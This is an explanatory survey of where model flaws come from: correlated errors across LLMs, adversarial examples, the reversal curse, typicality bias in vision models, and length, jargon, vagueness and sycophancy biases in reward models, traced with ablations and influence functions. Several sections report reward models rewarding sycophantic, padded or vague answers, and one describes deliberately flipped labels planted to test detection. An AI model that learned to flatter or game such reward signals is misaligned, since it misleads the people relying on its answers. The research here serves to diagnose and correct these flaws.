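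Some of this agreement could come from the questions, because wrong options are rarely chosen equally often. Suppose one of the three wrong options gets 75 percent of wrong answers and the other two get 12.5 percent each. Two models that err independently would then agree 59 percent of the time when both are wrong, close to the Helm average. The popular option may be chosen more often because of something in the training data the models share, or because the question is badly written. The agreement rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

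When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. An AI labeller could pass the errors it shares with other models into preference data in the same way.

Correlations in forecasting are harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three work like "a single oracle with noise".

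This figure overstates how much the models share, because each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both models in a pair. Two forecasters who know nothing and pick their forecasts independently would still have correlated errors. If half the answers are yes and each forecaster's picks have a standard deviation of 0.2, the outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast a variance of 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25 / 0.29, or 0.86.

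The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared flaw. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests that overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback or the transformer design could explain the similarity, but does not try to separate their effects.

### Adversarial examples

Researchers have traced some widespread failures further by changing the suspected cause. One such failure involves adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others with different architectures.

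The same adversarial image often fools networks with different architectures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute this to non-robust features in the data, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Networks trained for accuracy use any pattern that helps, so different architectures tend to learn the same non-robust features.

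To test this, they first built a training set that contained mainly robust features. They started with a network trained adversarially, which means minimising the loss under the worst small change to each image. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until this network represented the two in nearly the same way. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced classifiers that did well both on normal test images and under attack. When they repeated the process using an ordinary network, the classifiers were accurate but had almost no resistance to attack.

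Their second dataset kept only the non-robust features. They altered each image very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a new class, then labeled it with that class. The labels look wrong to a person. Yet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, a classifier trained on these images got 63.3 percent of the original test images right when the new classes were random. It got 43.7 percent right when each original class had its own fixed replacement, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

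Faint robust features in the altered images may explain some of this success. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that they could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88 percent accuracy in the random-class version, which still leaves most of the accuracy unexplained.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the second dataset. The more an architecture learned from that dataset, the more often the original network's adversarial examples fooled it. This is better evidence than finding that all five are vulnerable, because it links the size of the flaw in each architecture to how well that architecture learns the suspected cause.

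The data are therefore a cause, but so is the objective. Adversarial training on the original images makes networks more resistant, so changing the loss alone also reduces the flaw. The robust dataset also depended on the adversarial loss, because a network trained with that loss helped to build it. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability does not stem from a specific training method, but that conclusion is too strong under the definition of a cause used here.

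Some adversarial examples are specific to one network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes to images that would fool one network but not ten others trained from different random starting weights. The resulting images fooled the target 98.6 percent of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time. Standard adversarial examples fooled the new network 52.1 percent of the time. A classifier trained on the new images with changed labels, as in the second experiment above, got only 2.5 percent of the original test images right, so the new images contained little that was useful for the real task.

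Nakkiran also trained networks to tell all-black images from all-white ones, a task with no obvious fragile patterns. The images had slight pixel noise, and 10 percent of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can resist very large changes to these images. But a network trained until it fitted almost all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Stopping after one pass through the data produced a robust network, so the flaw needed both wrong labels and long training.

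Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed non-robust features were the only source of adversarial examples. The statement that every network has adversarial examples covers at least two flaws, one that networks share and one particular to each network. Similarly, five reward models may each overrate some bad answers for different reasons. A common cause is more likely if they overrate the same ones.

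### The reversal curse

A language model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to answer a question that requires "B is A". This failure, known as the reversal curse, affects models that predict text from left to right. We cannot determine whether the failure comes from the order of facts in the training text or from the objective by replicating it across such models, because all of them learn to predict the next token.

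In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) changed the objective. They hid a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and trained the network to fill them in from the rest. Each entry below is the percentage of questions answered exactly, where the questions follow the order of the training text (forward) or reverse it (backward).

| Training text | Next token, forward | Next token, backward | Random masking, forward | Random masking, backward |
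|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial keys and values | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Made-up biographies | 100 | 0 | 100 | 68 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14 | 4.3 | 11 | 7.9 |

The main experiments used a different architecture for each objective, so architecture could have explained the differences in results. But Kitouni and colleagues also ran the experiments with a single architecture for all the objectives and found consistent results. The objective is therefore a cause. However, its effect is much smaller on Wikipedia text than on artificial data, and random masking lowers forward accuracy on Wikipedia text.

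Changing the data can work too. On the artificial task, adding copies of the data with the keys and values in the opposite order solved the problem under the next-token objective, but reversing the text token by token did not.

The architecture can also make a large difference once the objective has changed. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that masking alone does not fully explain why these models suffer less from the reversal curse. Filling the gap in "___ is B" teaches a network to predict A from B when A comes first, but doesn't guarantee that it can fill the gap in "B is ___".

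Researchers trained small one-layer transformers with random masking on sequences in one order, then tested them on the opposite order. The networks differed only in their positional encoding, which represents each token's position. For ten-token sequences, accuracy on the opposite order was 11.5 percent with a learned vector for each position. It was 43.1 percent with RoPE, which rotates vectors according to their position, and 99.8 percent with ALiBi, which adjusts attention according to distance. Accuracy on the original order was at least 98 percent with all three.

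Jeon and colleagues explain this by separating the associations a network stores from the attention it uses to retrieve them. In their one-layer model, B's contribution to predicting A is the attention to B multiplied by a stored association from B to A. RoPE and ALiBi affect only the attention, so an association learned in one order is still available in the other. Learned position vectors become part of the association, which makes it harder to reuse in the other order.

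A one-layer next-token model scored zero on the opposite order. Jeon and colleagues do not report next-token results for all three encodings, so the comparison is incomplete. But in Kitouni and colleagues' experiments, Mistral 7B, which uses RoPE, got only 5.2 percent of the backward Wikipedia questions right. Someone who compared only next-token models could easily have concluded that the architecture didn't matter.

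### Objects in unusual company

In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue that typicality bias comes from the training data because it persists across models. This bias makes vision models worse at recognising objects in unusual company, such as a skateboard with a cat. They counted how often objects appear together in COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and compared performance on objects with typical and atypical neighbours. Across five families of models, scores were 5 to 11 points lower with atypical neighbours.

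One detector, trained on another dataset before COCO, still had a gap of 5.7 points. Gairola and colleagues take this to indicate that the bias is "a property of the training distribution rather than dataset overfitting". The result is evidence against overfitting to COCO alone, but it does not identify the training distribution as the source.

The flaw's persistence is more informative here than in the reward model example because the five families also have different objectives, which makes it hard to blame a single loss. However, all these objectives reward the use of any cue that helps with the task, and the models were all tested on the same photos, which may be harder for reasons other than the neighbours.

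The comparisons of scale do not settle this. With model size fixed, going from 400 million to about 2 billion pretraining images widened the gap on the team's synthetic test scenes from 10.8 to 14.7 points. But larger collections of natural photos presumably still show objects alongside the things they usually appear with, so the amount of data is not the right thing to vary.

The better test changed which objects appeared together during training. An existing method, XPaste, pastes randomly chosen objects into the training images. The team's own method favours objects that rarely appear with the image's main object. The table gives the typical score minus the atypical score for a classifier (DINOv3) and a detector (Co-DINO). Each model's loss stayed the same throughout.

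| Model | Training images | Gap on COCO photos | Gap on synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Standard | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| DINOv3 | Random pasting | 4.1 | −0.7 |
| DINOv3 | Atypical pasting | 3.9 | −0.8 |
| Co-DINO | Standard | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| Co-DINO | Random pasting | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| Co-DINO | Atypical pasting | 8.8 | 1.0 |

This is good evidence that, on synthetic scenes, the training images are a cause. Most of the improvement came from random pasting, which already weakens the link between an object and its usual neighbours. To check whether poor rendering explained the original gap, the team also asked people to identify the main object. They succeeded in 98.3 percent of scenes where it appeared alone and 97.3 percent of scenes with neighbours it never has in COCO, while a standard DINOv3 classifier fell from 98 to 67 percent.

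The evidence is weaker for real photographs, where most of the gap remained after pasting. Some of the gap depends on how the team defined which objects usually appear together. When they used co-occurrence counts from another dataset, the gaps shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points. The rest could come from pretraining or from other differences between the two sets of photos.

There is some evidence that pretraining is a source of the flaw. When the team kept DINOv3's pretrained weights fixed and trained only a final layer, atypical pasting left a gap of 6.0 points on synthetic scenes. The gap disappeared when all the weights were trainable.

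Gairola and colleagues also tried erasing existing neighbours from some training images instead of adding unusual ones. This reduced the synthetic gap only from 20.0 to 18.2 points and slightly widened the gap on real photos. Their explanation is that a network needs to see an object in varied company, and erasing its neighbours mostly shows it alone. Someone who ran only this ablation might have wrongly ruled out the data as the source of the flaw.

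OpenCLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions, had the largest gap on real photos, at 11.0 points. The pasting experiments included only one model pretrained on image-text pairs from the web, a detector that uses text prompts, and did not include OpenCLIP. The main evidence that the training data cause OpenCLIP's flaw is therefore still that other models have the same flaw.

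## When is the preference data the source?

Preference data can give a reward model a flaw in four ways, and an experiment that detects one of them can miss the others.

Some labels are wrong because an annotator misread an answer or missed a false claim. Random mistakes shrink the score gaps between good and bad answers but don't create new preferences. Suppose annotators choose a clearly better answer 90 percent of the time, and one label in ten is then flipped at random. The rate falls to 82 percent, and the Bradley-Terry score gap that best fits the labels falls from 2.197 to 1.516, but the better answer still scores higher. For two equally good answers the rate stays at 50 percent, so random errors can't produce a length bias. Mistakes that consistently favor one kind of answer can produce a bias, for example if hurried annotators trust confident answers they haven't checked.

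Other labels accurately record a preference that developers don't want the model to learn. If annotators do prefer bullet points, hiring more annotators of the same kind will produce more labels that favor them.

A feature can also correlate with quality. Longer answers often contain more information, so annotators who care only about information will still tend to choose the longer one. Every label is then correct, but the dataset has too few pairs in which the longer answer is not the more informative one.

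Finally, the data may not cover a situation. For example, the feeding robot's training movements almost never approached the mouth from behind. In such cases the preference pairs don't determine the score, so it depends on the objective and backbone.

| Fault in the data | Does more of the same data help? | Change to the data that tests for it |
|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | Yes, they average out | Relabel the pairs more carefully |
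| Unwanted tastes | No | Relabel with other annotators or instructions |
| Feature that accompanies quality | No | Add pairs in which the two come apart |
| Missing coverage | No | Add pairs of the missing kind |

If relabelling leaves a flaw in place, the data could still be responsible, because relabelling does nothing about missing pairs.

### Length imbalance in open datasets

In many open preference datasets, the chosen response is usually the longer one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) measured how often this happened in three of them. The rate was 55.7 percent in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions; 59.6 percent in Stack, where upvotes on a technical forum decided the label; and 63.1 percent in RLCD, where a language model wrote the better and worse responses from different prompts.

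*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 commonly used datasets. But the difference can be very small. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

*Explaining Length Bias* treats the imbalance as a sign of length bias in human labelling. But the same imbalance would appear if annotators ignored length and longer responses were better. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) point out that length and content vary together in natural responses, so natural pairs cannot isolate the effect of either. They therefore write some pairs that vary only the length and others that vary only the content.

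When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of responses with the same content, people chose the longer version only 33.7 percent of the time. These people did not label the open datasets, and the longer versions were padded by GPT-4o, which may be more annoying than natural wordiness. Still, the result suggests that much of the imbalance comes from longer responses having better content rather than from people liking length itself.

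### Five features in the Skywork data

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of the flaws in their four reward models, all trained on Skywork v0.2. Two are Skywork's own models, built on Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. The other two are fine-tuned versions of GRM reward models built on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, so the two pairs may differ in training as well as backbone.

The researchers used 100 queries for each of the five features. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy queries expressed opinions, and the vagueness queries asked about language-processing research. GPT-4o wrote the responses and made the counterfactual pairs. Online annotators judged four of the features, but the researchers judged vagueness themselves because it required technical knowledge. The human target for vagueness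 is therefore less independent, since the researchers knew what the study was testing.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs. They chose the longer version 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.9 percent for people.

The team then examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response had a list, that response was labelled as preferred 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent.

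Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly differences in each feature correlated with choices on the counterfactual pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices than of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations and not their signs. On average, the models favoured these features and people slightly avoided them.

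### Can the data alone explain the gap?

We should expect some amplification from the data. If labels favour jargon 54.4 percent of the time among otherwise equal responses, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward gap is ln(0.544/0.456) = 0.18. This gap is small, but the model still ranks the response with jargon first every time, as in the 60/40 length example. So a model that fits the labels perfectly can turn a weak correlation in the labels into a strong one in its choices.

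The difference in sign is harder to explain. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlations in the training sample were close to those for people on the counterfactual pairs, so the labels do not obviously explain why the models favour padded or vague responses.

But a simple correlation can miss such a reason. Suppose each pair in a dataset has one vague response and one specific one. In half the pairs the two are equally good, and the labels favour the vague one 60 percent of the time. In the other half the vague response is worse, and the labels favour it 40 percent of the time. Overall the labels favour vague responses half the time, so the correlation is zero. But a model that can recognise quality will still learn to score the vague response 0.405 higher when the two are equally good.

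The labels also came from different judges. Most of Skywork's labels reflect ArmoRM's scores, which may not match the preferences of the people in the study. The reward models could then disagree with people because they correctly learned to match ArmoRM's scores.

Evidence also suggests that the source is broader than Skywork's data. When the team asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which have no known connection to Skywork's labels, to pick the better response, they also departed from human judgements, most of all on length and vagueness. Similar preference data at other companies could explain this, but so could pretraining text.

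The correlations are therefore consistent with the preference data being the source of the flaws, but they do not prove it, because all four reward models learned from the same dataset and the study did not measure what their backbones favoured before reward training.

### Adding pairs that penalise a feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues next changed the data. They searched Skywork for pairs in which neither response had a given feature, then had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it. The original chosen response remained the chosen one. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature, added 250 ordinary examples for structure and for jargon, and fine-tuned the existing reward models on this data.

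The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew towards the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
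| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The evidence that training improved the models' agreement with people is good only for vagueness and jargon. After training, the models chose longer responses less often, but their agreement with people on individual pairs barely improved. Agreement on structure may have got worse because the models already chose lists about as often as people did, and the new pairs made them choose lists less often than that.

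The team also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, using 500 pairs for each. Length skew fell from 60.1 to 45.2 percent, jargon from 47.5 to about 23, and vagueness from about 61 to 38.5. The RewardBench score fell by about 0.9 percent.

This experiment is more informative than the correlations because it changed the data while keeping each model's backbone the same. But further training could itself change the scores, so the experiment needs a control in which the same models train on an equal number of ordinary pairs. The new pairs would reduce a preference for vagueness even if it came from pretraining, so the experiment shows that data can weaken the flaw but not that Skywork's labels introduced it.

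### A length bias that changed direction

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured length bias using school maths problems, where correctness is easy to check. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct answer and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. It then rewrote the correct answer more verbosely, averaging 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is the original or the verbose version.

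The oldest of the five models tested was a 2023 reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The other four learned from newer datasets whose curators had tried to remove the preference for length. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model scored the correct answer higher.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
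| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |

DeBERTa rewarded verbosity, while the newer models penalised it. A plain correlation between score and length would have hidden this difference. On RewardBench 2, that correlation was positive for all five models (0.27 to 0.61), perhaps because better responses in the benchmark tend to be longer.

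A length bias that changes sign is also stronger evidence than one that only shrinks. Better models may have less of every flaw, so many kinds of improvement could bring the bias closer to zero, but general improvement would not take it past zero. The change of sign also counts against explanations in which something constant sets the bias's direction. The Skywork V2 models are still transformers trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, so neither the architecture nor the loss can be enough to make a reward model favour length.

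However, the comparison with DeBERTa doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the backbone changed too. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, since the smallest Qwen model also penalised verbosity and is only slightly larger than DeBERTa. But DeBERTa performed at chance on the concise answers, so it may have relied on length because it couldn't judge the maths.

Comparisons among the newer models are weak evidence that the data affects the penalty for verbosity more than the backbone does. The three Skywork models share their data but have different backbones, and their penalties range from 7.5 to 13.9 points. The Skywork and Allen AI models on Llama 3.1 8B have the same backbone design but different data, and their penalties are 17.5 points apart. The second comparison covers only two models, and their training settings may differ too. Some of the penalty may be deserved,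 because an 8-billion-parameter model can introduce mistakes when it expands an answer.

A bias against expressions of uncertainty did not reverse. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and by at least 9.4 points in every model. Curators had worked on length and may not have changed how the data treats uncertainty. But a bias that doesn't reverse could equally come from the loss or from pretraining, so this result is much weaker evidence about the source.

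Fein and colleagues also found that reward models are sensitive to the position of the correct option in a list. The direction of this bias did vary between models. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the others favoured the first over the last. The cause could be missing coverage, since reward models rarely train on multiple-choice questions. Models trained on the same data can behave quite differently on inputs the data barely cover. On the maths questions, for example, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 17.2 points for the smallest Skywork model but under 8 for the two larger ones.

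### A preference for familiar text

Some annotator preferences are harder to notice than a preference for long answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators favour typical text, to which a language model with no preference training assigns high probability. The idea is plausible because people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process.

Good answers may also be more typical, so the team needed to separate the two. They used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness, and formed 6,874 pairs in which both responses had the same correctness rating. They then fitted

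P(response A is rated more helpful) = σ(α × (ℓ_A − ℓ_B)),

where ℓ is a response's average log-probability per token under a pretrained model. If typicality made no difference, α would be zero. The experiment in *Verbalized Sampling* gave an α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in typicality to one above it raised a response's chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points.

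This result did not involve training a reward model, so the pattern was already in the ratings and cannot have come from Bradley-Terry training or a reward model's backbone. It is less clear that the pattern is an unwanted preference, because two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clearer text may be both more typical and more helpful.

In a second test, the team gave five pretrained models 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The models assigned a higher probability to the chosen response between 51.6 and 61.7 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of a preference for typical text, because the pairs were not matched for correctness. In addition, most of the labels in one of the datasets, Skywork, reflect ArmoRM's scores rather than human preferences.

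If the taste for typical text is real, collecting more data will not remove it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve a bias towards such text. How much this taste contributes to the flaws of actual reward models remains untested. To find out, researchers could train reward models on HelpSteer pairs with and without the link between typicality and helpfulness.

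### Changing only the data

The preference data count as a source of a flaw only if changing the data alone changes the flaw. Singhal and colleagues came close to testing this for length bias in 2023, using Llama 7B throughout.

They grouped the pairs in each dataset by difference in length, then discarded pairs until the longer response was chosen as often as the shorter one in each group. For example, they kept as many pairs in which the chosen response was 20 tokens longer as pairs in which it was 20 tokens shorter. In a separate experiment, they added random pairings, which labeled a response that had originally lost as better than a response to a different prompt. These pairs train the model to favor responses that fit the prompt.

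The table shows the correlation between reward and length among eight responses to the same prompt, with accuracy on held-out preferences in brackets.

| Dataset | Original data | Balanced for length | With random pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 (61.5%) | −0.13 (52.6%) | 0.35 (62.5%) |
| Stack | 0.55 (70%) | −0.09 (61.9%) | 0.37 (72.6%) |
| RLCD | 0.67 (80%) | 0.62 (73.1%) | 0.43 (80%) |

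The best evidence that the data are a source comes from Stack, where balancing removed the correlation and the model still predicted preferences well above chance. On WebGPT, the model lost the bias, but its accuracy also fell almost to chance. Balancing also made the datasets smaller, and without a size-matched control it is unclear how much that affected the results.

On RLCD, the data affect the length correlation, but the balance between longer and shorter chosen responses explains little of it. Balancing had little effect, while random pairings, which also changed only the data, reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43 with no loss of accuracy.

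The size of the imbalance was also a poor predictor of the size of the bias. WebGPT had the smallest imbalance of the three datasets but the strongest correlation between reward and length. Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap for each training pair, and most gaps stayed close to zero. Where the gap was large, the model usually gave the longer response the higher score, whether or not it was the chosen one. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy pairs may teach the model to rely on length. If so, counting how often the longer response wins across the whole dataset would miss the pairs that matter most.

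## How do influence functions trace a flaw to training pairs?

An ablation tests pairs that researchers already suspect. If a small set of pairs causes a reward model to rely on length, researchers first have to find those pairs among tens of thousands. They could retrain the model once without each pair, but for Skywork v0.2 that would take more than 70,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the results of all those runs from a single trained model. The method comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017.

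### The influence of one pair

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues give a compact derivation. Let θ stand for all the network's weights and J(θ) for the average loss over N training pairs, and suppose training has found the θ that minimises J. Now add a small extra amount ε of the loss on one pair, ℓ_m. The minimum moves slightly, and at its new position the total slope is zero:

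∇J(θ) + ε∇ℓ_m(θ) = 0.

The symbol ∇ means the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H(dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ_m = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ_m.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Researchers usually care about some test quantity f more than about the weights themselves. This could be the loss on held-out pairs, or the score gap between a long answer and an equally good short one. By the chain rule,

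influence of pair m on f = df/dε = −∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓ_m.

Each pair has weight 1/N in the average, so removing one corresponds to ε = −1/N. The predicted change in f is the influence multiplied by −1/N.

Read from right to left, the formula starts with ∇ℓ_m, the push that the pair gives to the weights. If the model already orders the pair correctly by a wide margin, this push is weak and the pair has little influence. H⁻¹ turns the push into a movement of the weights. The movement is small in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the other pairs hold the weights in place, and larger in flat directions. ∇f then picks out the part of the movement that affects the test quantity.

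If f is a loss, a positive influence means giving the pair more weight raises the loss, so the pair is harmful. If f is the score gap in favour of long answers, a positive influence means the pair adds to the length bias. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the opposite sign, so a positive score marks a training example that supports the model's prediction.

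### Ten pairs and one weight

Suppose a reward model has a single weight w, which it adds to the score of the longer response. It learns from ten pairs of equally good responses, and people chose the longer response in six and the shorter in four. As in the earlier 60/40 example, the fitted weight is 0.405, which gives the longer response a 0.6 chance of being chosen.

For one of the six pairs, the slope of the loss is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The second derivative is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for every pair, so H is also 0.24. The pair's influence on w is therefore −(−0.4)/0.24 = 1.667, and removing it should change w by −1.667/10 = −0.167.

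Retraining on the other nine pairs gives a weight of ln(5/4) = 0.223, a change of −0.182. The formula underestimates this change because it extrapolates linearly from the fitted weight, which is less accurate when a tenth of the data is removed. With 600 pairs against 400, the predicted and exact effects of removing one of the 600 agree to three significant figures.

The four pairs in which people chose the shorter response each have more influence, because the model predicts the opposite choice. Each has a slope of 0.6 and an influence on w of −0.6/0.24 = −2.5. Removing one should raise w by 0.25, and the exact increase is 0.288.

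### The test set decides which pairs look harmful

Let f now be the loss on a held-out pair in which people chose the shorter response. The slope of f with respect to w is 0.6. Each of the six pairs has an influence of 0.6 × 1.667 = +1.0 and looks harmful, while each of the four pairs has an influence of 0.6 × (−2.5) = −1.5 and looks helpful.

If people chose the longer response in the held-out pair, the slope is −0.4 and the influences become −0.667 and +1.0. Every sign has reversed, although the model and its training data are the same.

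A held-out set with the same 60/40 split as the training data is even less useful, because the slopes cancel (0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0) and no training pair has any influence. Roughly the same thing happens in a large model that has fitted the general pattern of its data without memorising it. An influence function therefore cannot find a flaw that is also in the test data. Researchers need test pairs on which the flaw lowers accuracy, so they must already have a fair idea of what the flaw is.

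The test quantity can also describe a change in behaviour. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, looked for the preference pairs that made language models more biased or less truthful. They built test pairs from a model's answers before and after a stage of training, then calculated how much each preference pair pushed the reward model towards the later answers. The examples they present mostly match intuition, but this is weaker evidence than retraining without those preference pairs would provide.

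### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The Hessian has one row and one column per weight, so a language model's Hessian is far too large to invert. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on Llama 3 8B with LoRA, so their gradients had only 42 million entries, but the full Hessian would still have had about 1.8 quadrillion.

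Inverting H may not make sense, because training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and a large network has many directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights near their current values and so never has negative curvature. The damping term λI adds a little curvature in every direction, which guarantees an inverse. The result describes how the weights would shift if they had to stay close to their present values and keep the network's outputs similar, rather than how they would shift under full retraining.

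Researchers save a lot of work by first computing H⁻¹∇f, which they need only once per test quantity, and then taking its dot product with the gradient of each training pair. The first step still takes a lot of computation, and there are several ways to do it.

Iterative methods start from a guess and improve it repeatedly, using only products of the Hessian with a vector. Each product takes at least as much compute as a gradient, and one popular method, LiSSA, often needs thousands of them.

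EK-FAC instead simplifies the matrix. It treats the network's layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a matrix of 16.8 million rows with two of about 4,100 rows each. EK-FAC then corrects the amount of curvature in each direction. Grosse and colleagues applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and found it about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster.

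Min and colleagues used DataInf, which builds the curvature from the gradients of individual pairs. A matrix made from one gradient plus damping has a simple formula for its inverse. DataInf averages these inverses instead of inverting the average, so it only has to compute dot products between gradients. In the ten-pair example without damping, this gives an inverse of 4.86 instead of the correct 1/0.24 = 4.17. Every influence is therefore 17 percent too large, but the ranking of pairs stays the same. With millions of weights, the ranking can change too. The worst-case error grows with the size of the layers, so DataInf suits LoRA better than full training.

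Storage is also a problem, because the gradients of 100,000 pairs would take up 16 terabytes. Min and colleagues shuffled each gradient's entries, applied a random projection and added up the results in equal-sized bins. This roughly preserves dot products and shrinks each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, so the whole set takes about 26 gigabytes. Computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours for 100,000 pairs, and calculating the influences then took 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours.

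### Finding planted and real labelling errors

To test the method on a flaw with a known source, Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.56 percent of the labels, about 980, to favour the longer response. In a second set they flipped 4.17 percent to favour the more sycophantic response, as rated by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They trained a reward model on each set and ranked the training pairs by their influence on the loss on held-out pairs. For length, these were 2,629 pairs in which people chose the shorter response, and for sycophancy, 171 pairs in which they chose the less sycophantic one.

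The table gives the AUC, the chance that a random flipped pair ranks above a random unflipped one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Ranking pairs by | Length flips | Sycophancy flips |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Uncertainty of the reward model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from held-out pairs (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
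| Distance from held-out pairs (nearest neighbours) | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Influence functions also outperformed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which picked the more helpful response in each pair. At the same false-alarm rate, influence functions caught 5.3 percentage points more of the length flips than GPT-4o and 14.8 percentage points more of the sycophancy flips.

For length, a more informative baseline would be a cruder rule that flags every pair whose chosen response is longer. It would catch all the planted errors, along with well over half of the other pairs. Its AUC would be between 0.64 and 0.70, higher than that of any alternative to influence in the table. Influence still does better, so its scores must reflect more than which response is longer.

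The ranking is much too noisy to establish that any individual pair is mislabeled. A threshold that catches 80 percent of the length flips also flags 34 percent of the unflipped pairs. Only about 790 of the 5,500 flagged pairs are planted errors, although some of the others may be mistakes by the original annotators.

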